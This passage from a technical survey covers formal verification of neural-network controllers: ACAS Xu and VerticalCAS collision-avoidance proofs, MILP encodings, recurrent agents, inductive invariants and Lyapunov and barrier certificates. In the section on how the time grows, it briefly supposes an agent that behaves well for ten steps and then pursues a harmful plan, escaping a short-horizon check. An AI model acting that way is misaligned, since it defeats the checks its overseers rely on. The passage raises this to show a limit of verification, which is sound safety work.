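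Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used ordinary MDPs for controllers that sometimes fail. Their follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses interval MDPs for networks that choose their actions at random. For each cell, an optimiser finds the network's lowest and highest probability of picking each action. The result is an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

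*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes the time limit and allows randomness in the environment. Refinement is harder in this setting because a counterexample is usually a set of paths whose probabilities total more than the permitted probability. For example, two paths with a probability of 0.06 each would together exceed a limit of 0.1. But if the first is possible only from one start and the second only from another, no single start exceeds the limit and the counterexample is spurious. The paper's program obtained useful bounds on problems of which existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost none.

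Any such bound is only as good as the probabilities in the environment model.

### ACAS Xu, from collision back to first contact

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table. They then trained the 45 networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and receives five numbers: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height determine which network runs. The advice is to turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or to do nothing.

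To verify the whole loop, Bak and Tran changed the system so that it rounds the state to the centre of a cell before the network receives it. The network then gives the same advice everywhere in a cell, and the verifier can find that advice by running the network once. It doesn't need to bound the network's output, so the type and size of network hardly matter. The analysis works backwards:

1. Cut the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, into cells.
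2. For each cell, compute exactly which states could lead into it one second later.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep the states where the advice really does lead into the cell.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the program had 1,267,200 cells to check, and it usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the collisions with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. When a replay is safe, the method halves the cells and tries again. In one of the real failures, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear.

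Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases and proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Limiting the intruder's speed was less successful. The program found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, in which the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but very different inputs to a network, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

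The 32-minute proof applies only to the rounded system, so the identity condition fails unless engineers deploy the rounding as well. Bak and Tran suggest doing so, which they expect to reduce performance only slightly. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone undetected. Known methods can cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

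Other researchers had earlier built a forward abstraction of HorizontalCAS, a similar system with smaller networks. Even with both speeds fixed, they needed 74 million cells and 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran verified the larger ACAS Xu networks with 38,400 cells in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours. The forward method had some advantages, since it could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots and needed no rounding. However, a collision it finds in the abstraction may not correspond to a real one.

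### VerticalCAS and the choice of pilot

VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Their inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally. In the 2026 competition, tools tracked the continuous quantities with reachable sets and stored the previous advisory as a discrete state.

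The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it, 25 seconds before they meet. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. Pilots can follow the same advice with different accelerations, so the tools assumed either a middle value or the value that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

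| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Refuted |
| −25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| −28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same answers on all eight cases and took less than 0.4 seconds for each. JuliaReach was run only with the middle acceleration and gave the same four answers.

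At −22.5, the answer depends entirely on how the pilot is assumed to behave, so this is a question about the model condition. Even the worst-acceleration proof doesn't quite cover every pilot, because it covers only the acceleration that is most dangerous at each one-second step. A different acceleration that looks harmless at that step could lead to worse advice later.

The refutations at −25.5 and −28.5 are not evidence against the networks, because no advice could have satisfied the formula. The benchmark limits acceleration to a third of gravity. An aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second from 129 feet above the intruder would be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot pulled up that hard at once. Violating the formula also doesn't mean the aircraft collide, because they are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. For the same reason, the successful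 proofs cover only the time before a collision could happen.

### Why the number of cells explodes

A grid with m cells per variable has mⁿ cells for n variables. The number of pieces grows exponentially in the same way when an initial set is split, but a grid also has to cover everywhere the agent might go. For ACAS Xu, the cell sizes that gave 1.3 million collision cells would give about 1.5 billion cells over the full operating range, before counting the previous advice. Working backwards avoids most of these cells.

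Predicates can produce fewer states because they need not treat every variable equally. Even so, 80 predicates allow up to 2⁸⁰ combinations of true and false values. The verifier builds only the combinations the agent might reach, but Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit of their 2023 program at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

Another approach is to include the cells in training. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), the network receives the cell instead of the exact state, both during training and afterwards, so it has one action per cell. This is also true of the rounded version of ACAS Xu, but here the verified network is the one that developers trained. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues combine this kind of training with CEGAR, so that a failed proof can lead to finer cells and further training. Verification takes less computation with coarse cells, but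 the agent can't respond to differences within a cell.

Training on cells means each cell takes less computation to analyze, and it may reduce how many cells the agent needs. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables that matter independently. A learned abstraction could avoid that growth if safety depended on only a few features of a complicated environment. But the verifier would then have to prove that the ignored details cannot change the outcome, which again requires reasoning about the full system.

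## Exact checking with mixed-integer linear programming

Reachable sets and finite abstractions both approximate the loop, so a failed proof often doesn't show whether the system can violate the specification. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) avoids this problem for a fixed number of steps, because the solver gives either a proof or a counterexample if it finishes. A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, and solvers are fast even when the list is long. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which lets it express either-or choices. The verifier writes the network, the environment model and the opposite of the specification as one such program. Any solution is a trajectory that breaks the specification, and if no solution exists, the specification holds for that number of steps.

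### Encoding a ReLU

Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A binary variable d, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is active. The output z equals ReLU(x) exactly when some d satisfies four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u·d, z ≤ x − l(1 − d).

If d = 1, the fourth inequality becomes z ≤ x. Since z ≥ x as well, z = x, and x cannot be negative because z ≥ 0. If d = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, so z is zero and x cannot be positive.

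In the small loop, the next state is x − 0.5z, with l = −1 and u = 1. Setting d = 1 gives x/2, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. Setting d = 0 gives x, which ranges from −1 to 0. Together the two cases give the exact reachable set, [−1, 0.5].

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used an earlier version with one large constant M in place of −l and u for every ReLU. They applied it to a controller network for balancing a pole on a cart, analyzing the network on its own, and proved that over a range of positions and speeds it strongly favors pushing right when the pole leans right.

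The constant M must be large enough. With M = 0.5 in the small loop, a start at 0.8 would fit neither case, since d = 1 would require z ≤ 0.5 and d = 0 would require x ≤ 0. The encoding would exclude all starts above 0.5, so the solver would miss any failure there.

The encoding is exact for real numbers, but solvers compute with floating-point numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti warn that rounding can therefore produce a false "safe" answer, so such an answer isn't automatically a proof. They let the computed values deviate very slightly from the equations so that rounding doesn't eliminate a valid solution.

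### Branch and bound

Trying every combination of N binary variables would mean solving 2ᴺ linear programs. Solvers avoid most of them with branch and bound:

1. Let every binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, and solve the resulting linear program.
2. If it has no solution, discard the case, because no trajectory in it breaks the specification.
3. If every binary variable in the solution happens to be 0 or 1, report the solution as a counterexample.
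4. Otherwise, choose a variable with a fractional value, create one case where it is 0 and one where it is 1, and start again with each.

Discarding a case is sound because the linear program in step 1 allows every solution of the original problem, and usually some extra ones. The method is also complete because there are only finitely many binary variables to branch on.

For a single ReLU, the relaxed problem in step 1 allows any z from max(0, x) up to the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Linear bound propagation uses the same upper line. Branch and bound therefore starts from an approximation much like those used to compute reachable sets, and splits cases only where the approximation is too loose.

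For example, suppose we want to check whether a state of zero or more in the small loop can fall to −0.1 or below in one step. With l = −1 and u = 1, the relaxed problem has the solution x = 0, z = 0.5 and d = 0.5, which gives a next state of −0.25. No real trajectory does this, because the true output at x = 0 is zero. The solver then splits on d. If d = 1, the next state is x/2, which is at least zero. If d = 0, x can only be zero, and the next state is also zero. Neither case reaches −0.1, so the state cannot fall that far in one step.

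If M = 100 replaced the two bounds, the relaxed problem would allow a next state of −25. Checking the two cases would still give the exact answer, but in a network with hundreds of ReLUs, such a loose relaxation rarely lets the solver rule out a case early.

Good bounds can also remove binary variables before the search begins, since a ReLU doesn't need a binary variable if its input can have only one sign. In the example, the question restricts x to zero or more, so a verifier that used this restriction when computing l would have needed no binary variable.

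### Unrolling the loop

To check T steps, the verifier writes out the loop T times, with new variables for each step. In the small loop, step t has a state xₜ, a ReLU output zₜ and a binary variable dₜ, and the equation xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5zₜ connects it to the next step. A network with N ReLUs needs up to N × T binary variables. The car-following agent has 100 neurons and makes 50 decisions, so if all its neurons are ReLUs, the program has up to 5,000 binary variables.

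Ten steps of the small loop give 1,024 combinations of binary values, but only two need checking. If d₀ = 1, the initial state is zero or more, so every later state is too, and bound propagation can set all the later binary variables to 1. If d₀ = 0, the state never changes, and those variables can all be 0.

Larger agents rarely simplify this much. In 2018 Akintunde and colleagues unrolled a loop in which a network balances a pendulum. Each step added 246 binary variables, some for the agent and some for the environment. Checking one step took 0.06 seconds, and checking four took about two seconds. Checking eight steps, which cover 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion, took between 77 and 150 seconds.

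The checks found a fault in the agent, which could push the pendulum further left when it was already falling left. The solver proved that the pendulum could not speed up in the same way when it was falling to the right. A reachability tool might have returned "unknown" for both sides, and the engineers would not have learned that the agent treats them differently.

### Specifications with a time limit

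The same encoding can handle not only a single unsafe set but also bounded LTL formulas, which cover a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues show that any such formula can be rewritten as a finite combination of statements of the form "after i steps, this linear inequality holds". MILP can therefore decide the formula if the agent and environment are piecewise linear. Without a bound on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide every case.

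Suppose the specification for the small loop requires the state to fall to 0.1 or below within three steps. The solver looks for a trajectory that stays above 0.1 throughout. It finds one that starts at x = 1 and goes to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With a limit of four steps, no such trajectory exists, and the specification holds.

Uncertain environments make the problem larger. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each action has a limited number of possible outcomes. With three outcomes per step, ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences of outcomes. The paper uses a bounded version of computation tree logic (CTL), which can express that something happens on every possible path or on at least one.

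Tests on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a three-by-three grid of slippery ice while avoiding holes, compared two encodings. The agent may slide in the direction it chose or to either side. The first encoding puts all possible outcomes into one program and uses binary variables to choose among them. The second creates a separate program for each sequence of outcomes. To prove that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps, the single program took 58 minutes and the separate programs took ten seconds. At nine steps the single program reached its one-hour limit, while the separate programs proved safety for ten steps in under two minutes.

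The difference comes from the bounds. A single program needs bounds wide enough to cover every square where the agent might land, and those bounds loosen as they pass through the network. Each separate program fixes which way the agent slid, so it can compute each position exactly. In the safety proofs, bounds alone eliminated every separate program, so the MILP solver was not needed.

The agent avoided the holes but could not guarantee reaching the goal at a given step, so it met the first grade of guarantee but not the second. The network may not be the cause, because the agent starts in a corner where any direction it chooses could make it slide into a wall. If hitting a wall leaves the agent where it is, it can stay in the corner for any number of steps, and no policy could satisfy the specification. The solver correctly reports the failure, but people have to work out whether to retrain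 the agent or change the specification.

### Agents with memory

Many useful agents need memory because a single observation doesn't give them enough information. A recurrent network has memory, so its next action can depend on everything it has observed so far.

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) deal with this in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* by unrolling the network as well as the loop. For the action at each step n, they build a separate, equivalent memoryless network that takes all n observations as input at once. That network contains n copies of the recurrent layer, so eight actions require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies.

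The details of the unrolling greatly affect the program's size and solving time. One version multiplies all the observations by the network's weights at the start and carries the results forward until the network needs them. For their pendulum agent, which has 16 memory units, that is 16 numbers per observation. The other version carries the original observation, which is only two numbers. At eight steps, the second version reduced the program from 11,130 variables to 4,970 and the solving time from 4–12 minutes to 0.7 seconds.

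*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids most of the copying by treating the memory as variables that one step passes to the next, like the state of the environment. Each step then adds only one copy of the network, so eight actions need eight copies instead of 36.

Hosseini and colleagues later combined this recursive encoding with bound propagation. Their verifier first tries to prove the specification with bounds alone. If that fails, it uses the bounds to fix as many binary variables as possible, then runs the MILP solver on the rest.

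A small example from their 2025 paper shows why both parts help. A recurrent network receives two numbers p and q at each step, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Its first layer computes

r = ReLU(q − p) and s = ReLU(p + q).

Its output m, which is also its memory, starts at zero and changes according to

new m = ReLU(r − s + old m).

Interval bounds put r between 0 and 1 and s between 0 and 2, so r − s could be as high as 1. The upper bound on m is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two steps and 3 after three. If the specification is that m never exceeds 2, the proof fails at the third step.

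The intervals don't capture that r and s depend on the same inputs. For r to be 1, p must be 0 and q must be 1, but then s is also 1. Linear bounds keep part of this connection and reduce the possible growth to 0.5 per step, but this only delays the failure until the fifth step.

The exact encoding has two cases. If q is at least p, then r − s = (q − p) − (p + q) = −2p. If q is less than p, then r is zero and r − s = −(p + q). Neither value can be positive, so m stays at zero at every step. Bounds shorten this calculation because p + q is never negative, so the ReLU for s needs no binary variable.

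### How the time grows

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft in wind. The agent had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons each. The specification limited the lander's angle after a given number of steps, and they tested three such limits. The table shows the range of times in seconds, and a dash means the method timed out at 10,000 seconds.

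| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | – | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | – | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | – | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At five steps, the recursive encoding is about 100 times faster than unrolling. Adding bounds makes the recursive encoding another 3.5 to 4 times faster at ten steps, although the paper describes the gain as around an order of magnitude. For the first two steps, bounds alone are enough to give an answer almost immediately.

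Neither improvement stops the time from growing roughly exponentially with the number of steps. Between seven and ten steps, the combined method's time rises by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.8 per step. If this continued, 20 steps would take between about 11 hours and two days, and 30 steps would take at least about six weeks. A computer ten times as fast could check only four or five more steps in the same time.

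Adding agents makes the problem larger. Hosseini and colleagues also tested two and four agents that must spread out over a set of landmarks. Each agent had two recurrent layers of only eight neurons, so four agents together had 64 ReLUs per step. The specifications were about whether the first agent would reach a landmark and stay there, or keep returning to one. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, which went up to nine.

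These results suggest that exact checking is best suited to finding failures that occur soon after the start. The short horizon is a serious limitation for alignment, because an agent that behaves well for ten steps and then pursues a harmful plan would pass the check. The proof would be correct, but it would cover only those ten steps.

### Environments and networks that are not piecewise linear

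MILP requires every part of the loop to consist of linear pieces. A ReLU network does, but most physical environments do not. The pendulum's equations, for example, contain a sine. In 2018 Akintunde and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to imitate the nonlinear functions and encoded the networks instead. They suggest measuring the error as an average over sample points, but a small average error doesn't rule out a large error somewhere. They also note that errors matter more as the number of steps increases. The resulting proof applies to the imitation, so it supports the model condition only with a bound on the error that holds everywhere.

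A sound alternative is to enclose the nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. Air resistance, for instance, grows with the square of the speed v. For speeds between 0 and 1,

v − 0.25 ≤ v² ≤ v.

The verifier lets the resistance take any value in this band. The band is 0.25 high, which may be too loose for a proof. Dividing the speed range into k equal pieces and bounding the resistance separately on each reduces the height to 0.25/k², so two pieces give 0.0625 and ten give 0.0025. In a simple encoding, each piece needs a binary variable to show whether the speed is in it. Ten pieces over 50 steps would add 500 binary variables for this one function.

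OVERT, which Sidrane and colleagues published in 2022, and the later tool OvertPoly both use enclosures of this kind. Akinwande and colleagues explain that both tools encode the environment and the network in the same mixed-integer program, which preserves the connections between them. The enclosure of a function of several variables starts from a grid of points, each with a lower and an upper limit. The space between the points is divided into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and flat surfaces join the limits. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables in the function, but not necessarily with the number in the whole environment, because each function may depend on only a few.

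A proof that uses an enclosure still holds for the original equations, but a counterexample may be spurious because it could use a value inside the band that the true function never takes. The verifier then has to replay the counterexample on the original equations or use smaller pieces.

The network must meet the same requirement. Leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative input through, and functions that take a maximum have exact encodings because they consist of linear pieces. Sigmoid functions are curved, so they need an enclosure. Many networks with memory, such as LSTMs, also multiply one computed value by another, as do the attention layers in large language models. Hosseini and colleagues define their framework broadly enough to include LSTMs, but all the agents in their experiments use ReLUs.

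Akinwande and colleagues see this restriction and the poor scaling to large networks as the main weaknesses of MILP-based tools. Their verifier, CLIPPER, keeps branch and bound but replaces the MILP solver with linear bound propagation, which can process many cases in parallel on a GPU.

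## Guarantees without a time limit

A proof for 50 steps gives no information about step 51. In the small loop with a drag of 0.01 per step, for example, a verifier could correctly prove that an agent starting at −0.8 stays in [−1, 1] for 20 steps, although it leaves on step 21. A longer horizon still leaves later steps unproven, and exact checking slows down roughly exponentially as the horizon grows, so an agent that will run for years needs a proof that holds for any number of steps.

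### Sets that the loop cannot leave

An inductive invariant makes such a proof possible. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use the standard definition, which places three conditions on a set of states I:

1. Every initial state is in I.
2. From every state in I, every possible next state is also in I.
3. Every state in I is safe.

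By induction, the first two conditions keep the loop inside I forever, and the third ensures it is safe there. The second condition is usually the hardest to check, but it involves only one step.

In the original small loop, without the drag, [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant. It is both the initial set and the safe set, so only the second condition needs a proof. Interval arithmetic cannot prove it, because its range for the next state, [−1.5, 1], extends outside the set. Linear bounds give [−1, 0.5], which lies inside the set, so bounding one step proves safety for every step.

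A true property can still fail the second condition. Suppose a car is closing on another car that drives at constant speed. The gap is p, the closing speed is v, and the car can brake at up to B. A careful driver may always keep the gap positive, but "p > 0" is not inductive because it includes states that the careful driver never reaches and from which a crash is unavoidable. For example, if the gap is 1 metre, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared, the car will crash even at full braking.

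A better candidate is p > v²/(2B), which requires the gap to exceed the braking distance. If the car brakes fully for t seconds, both sides shrink by vt − Bt²/2, so the inequality remains true until the car stops closing in. Finding a stronger condition like this often takes some knowledge of the system.

### Why no algorithm settles every case

MILP can decide every bounded LTL formula for piecewise-linear agents and environments, but Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every unbounded one. Their proof relies on the fact that a recurrent network computing with exact numbers can simulate any computer program. They put such a network in an environment that copies the agent's last action into the next state. An algorithm that could decide whether the first number in that state ever exceeds a given threshold would also solve a problem about recurrent networks that other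 researchers had already proved undecidable.

This proof uses an agent with memory. An earlier paper gave a similar proof for memoryless agents, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that that proof needs a function with a jump, which a finite combination of ReLUs cannot produce. The memoryless case may still be undecidable, because an environment can store information between steps and so may give a memoryless agent the same power as one with memory.

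Undecidability rules out a method that decides every case, but many individual cases are easy, including the small loop. Rice's theorem places a similar limit on the analysis of ordinary programs, but programmers still prove many programs correct.

### Searching for invariants and lassos

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The first starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing, the collected set is the smallest invariant. In the small loop, the first step adds nothing because it leads from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5], which lies within [−1, 1].

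The second search starts from the whole state space and applies the loop repeatedly. If the state space were [−1, 2], one step would shrink it to [−1, 1], so every later state would satisfy the specification. The verifier would then need to check only the states before that step. If either search finds neither an invariant nor a violation within a fixed number of steps, it stops and returns "unknown".

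To refute a claim that something eventually happens, the verifier searches for a lasso, a trajectory that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, without the event having occurred. The agent could then repeat the cycle forever. In the small loop, the claim that x eventually comes within 0.1 of zero fails this way, because a trajectory from −0.8 returns to −0.8 after one step.

Both visits must belong to the same trajectory. The paper's pseudocode checks only whether the set of states reachable at one step overlaps the set from an earlier step, which is not enough. If the small loop starts in [0.2, 1] and the goal is to reach 0.1 or below, these sets overlap after one step, yet every trajectory reaches the goal within four steps. A MILP encoding avoids the error if it requires two states of one trajectory to be equal.

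Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. The specification was that the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle never exceeds a limit of 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The search covered at most nine steps.

- An agent with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons met all four limits, and each proof took between 5 and 12 seconds.
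- An agent with one layer of 16 neurons violated all four, which took less than three seconds to show in each case.
- For an agent with one layer of 32 neurons, the search proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds, but it timed out after 10,000 seconds on the limits of 6 and 18 degrees.

The two timeouts are odd, because a pole that never exceeds 4.5 degrees never exceeds 6 or 18 either. The first proof therefore covers the two larger limits, but the program handled each limit separately. The first and third agents have the same number of recurrent neurons, so size alone doesn't explain the difference in difficulty.

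These proofs use a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart-pole equations, so they hold for the original equations only if the invariant check allows for the approximation error at every step.

### Lyapunov functions

Developers can train a second neural network along with the policy instead of searching for a set directly. This network computes a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state, and the verifier checks an inequality about how that number changes. The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the training, because a bad certificate fails the check.

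A Lyapunov function V certifies stability, meaning that the agent brings the system to a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require that at every step

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(current state),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so the state approaches the target.

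The small loop has no such function on [−1, 1], because negative states never move towards zero. A second ReLU could make the action −0.5x everywhere, and V = |x| would then satisfy the inequality with κ = 0.5. From every start in [−1, 1], |x| would be at most 0.0625 after four steps, so the repaired agent would come within 0.1 of zero and stay there. This would be a guarantee of the second grade with no time limit.

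The inequality can also allow for disturbances. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues let a disturbance add at most w to V at each step. The set where V is at most ρ is still invariant if ρ is at least w/κ. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 pushes the repaired loop at every step, the state may never settle at zero, but once it is within 0.2 of zero, it stays within that distance.

The inequality has to hold throughout a region, which the verifier checks in a box around the target. For every state in the box, one of two things must be true:

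- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the certified region.
- V shrinks as required, and the next state is still in the box.

The verifier α,β-CROWN treats the policy, the environment model and V as one function and uses branch and bound to check these conditions over the box. Yang and colleagues repeat the check with different values of ρ to find the largest region that passes. Near the target, both sides of the inequality approach zero, so small errors in the bounds can make the proof fail.

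Earlier methods required V to shrink everywhere in the box, then certified only the largest set of the form V < ρ that fitted inside. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two variables start in the square [−1, 1]² and shrink by a tenth at each step, so the whole square is invariant. If V is the squared distance from the centre, the earlier methods certify only the circle that fits inside the square, or 79 per cent of its area. The certified share falls as the number of variables grows, and is only 8 per cent in six dimensions.

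### How large the certified systems are

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that this check does not require reasoning about trajectories of several steps. It needs one copy of the policy, whereas unrolling a loop for 50 steps needs 50. But the check must cover the whole certified region, which may be much larger than the initial set of a reachability proof, so the number of state variables becomes the main obstacle.

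*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to continuous time, where V must fall at every instant and not just from one decision to the next. The table compares the three papers. The flat quadrotor is a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. In the lidar version, the agent sees only distance readings and has to estimate the state, so the verifier also tracks the estimation error.

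| Paper | System | Variables | What the verifier proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Pendulum | 2 | Stability | 33 seconds |
| | Flat quadrotor | 6 | Stability | 1.1 hours |
| | Flat quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Stability | 8.9 hours |
| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Flat quadrotor | 6 | Stability | 49 seconds |
| | Flat quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Stability | 0.8 hours |
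| Li and colleagues, 2025 (continuous time) | Several small systems | 2 | Stability, except very near the target | 3–4 seconds |
| | Cart-pole | 4 | Stability, except very near the target | 21 hours |
| | Flat quadrotor | 6 | Only that the drone never leaves one set | 58 hours |
| | Full quadrotor | 12 | Nothing | – |

Yang and colleagues had searched for states that violate the inequality and trained on those. Shi and colleagues got their speedup by training the networks to improve the verifier's own bounds, so the final check needed far less splitting. The certified regions also grew, by factors of 16 and 164 for the two quadrotor tasks. The speedup depends on training the network for verification from the beginning, so it doesn't carry over to a network already trained for another purpose.

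Continuous-time systems are harder to verify because the condition multiplies the slope of V by the speed of the system, and linear bounds on products are loose. Even so, on the two-variable systems the 2025 method was about 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver that many earlier papers used.

Li and colleagues simulated over a million trajectories for the 12-variable quadrotor, and all of them reached the target. But a long enough search could find states where the learned V failed to shrink, so this V doesn't prove that the agent is stable, though it may well be.

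A valid certificate can also cover too few states to be of much use. Shi and colleagues point out that training could satisfy the inequality by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave hardly any states in the certified region. They therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards a larger region. A certificate may understate what the agent can do, too. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that a controller for levitating an iron ball, a system with three variables, works from a larger region than the proof covers.

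Other work improves the method without removing the limit on dimensions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to check. It also enlarges the certified region without retraining, but leaves systems with more variables to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls high-dimensional verification an open challenge for the field.

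### Barrier functions and random environments

Safety alone doesn't require the system to settle anywhere. A barrier function h is zero or more on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the tutorial by Li and colleagues requires that wherever h is zero or more,

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. At the edge of the set h is zero, so it cannot fall any further and the system cannot cross. Further inside, h may fall, but more slowly as the edge approaches. The discrete-time version is h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)h(current state), with α at most 1. In the original small loop h = 1 − |x| satisfies it, because |x| never grows.

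In the car example, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, p − v²/(2B). Full braking keeps h constant, which the condition always allows. At a constant closing speed, h falls at rate v, which the condition allows only if v is at most αh. The car therefore has to start braking before the gap shrinks to the braking distance.

The verifier again checks that every state in a box either satisfies the inequality or has a negative h. A related certificate, the control barrier function, requires only that some available action satisfy the inequality. This certificate proves that every state in the set has a safe action, but not that the network outputs one.

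In a random environment, h may fall on an unlucky step even if the agent is very unlikely to fail. A supermartingale certificate handles this with an average. It is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and satisfies

expected V(next state) ≤ V(current state)

at every safe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the initial value of V.

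Suppose a positive state x in the small loop halves with probability 0.9 and grows by half with probability 0.1, and that states of 1 or more are unsafe. With V = x, the expected next value is 0.9 × 0.5x + 0.1 × 1.5x = 0.6x, so V is a valid certificate. From x = 0.1, it bounds the probability of ever failing at 10 per cent. V = x⁵ is also valid, because its expected next value is about 0.79x⁵, and it lowers the bound to 0.001 per cent. Both bounds are correct for the same agent, so a high bound may reflect a poor certificate rather than a dangerous agent.

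When the noise has a few possible outcomes, the expected value is a weighted sum, which a verifier can bound like any other function. Continuous noise makes it an integral, which is harder to bound.

### Splitting the one-step check

Checking even one step can be too hard for a single tool, because general-purpose logic solvers do poorly on large networks and network verifiers often cannot handle the environment. Zhou and Tripakis therefore use both. A network verifier bounds the actions that the policy may take, and a logic solver checks that none of those actions can lead out of the invariant. The statement that connects the two parts is called a bridge.

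A bridge that describes only the actions is often too weak because, like interval arithmetic, it loses the connection between state and action. The bridge must also record which states go with which actions. In the original small loop, it can pair states in [−1, 0] with an action of 0, and states in [0, 1] with actions between −0.5 and 0. With this split, even interval arithmetic can show that the next state stays in [−1, 1], which proves the invariant.

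Zhou and Tripakis's program starts with the whole candidate set and splits it wherever the second half of the check fails. It handled networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons in seconds, whereas checking the problem without splitting timed out after an hour for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. Somebody still has to supply the candidate invariant. The program can sometimes show that a candidate is not inductive, but this doesn't prove the agent unsafe, since another candidate might work. The program could also keep splitting forever, although this never happened in their tests.

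### Reusing a proof about a control envelope

Engineers have already proved that many control strategies without neural networks are safe for unlimited time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) reuse these proofs in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Differential dynamic logic is a language for reasoning about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Engineers use it to prove that a control envelope, which specifies the allowed actions in each state, keeps the system safe whichever of those actions the controller chooses.

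Suppose the car's controller makes a decision at least once per second. The envelope always allows full braking, but it allows the car to hold its speed only if the gap will still exceed the braking distance a second later. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and full braking of 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 10 metres. The car can cover another 10 metres of the gap before the next decision, so it may hold its speed only if the gap is more than 20 metres. Within the envelope, a network can be trained for other aims, such as saving energy.

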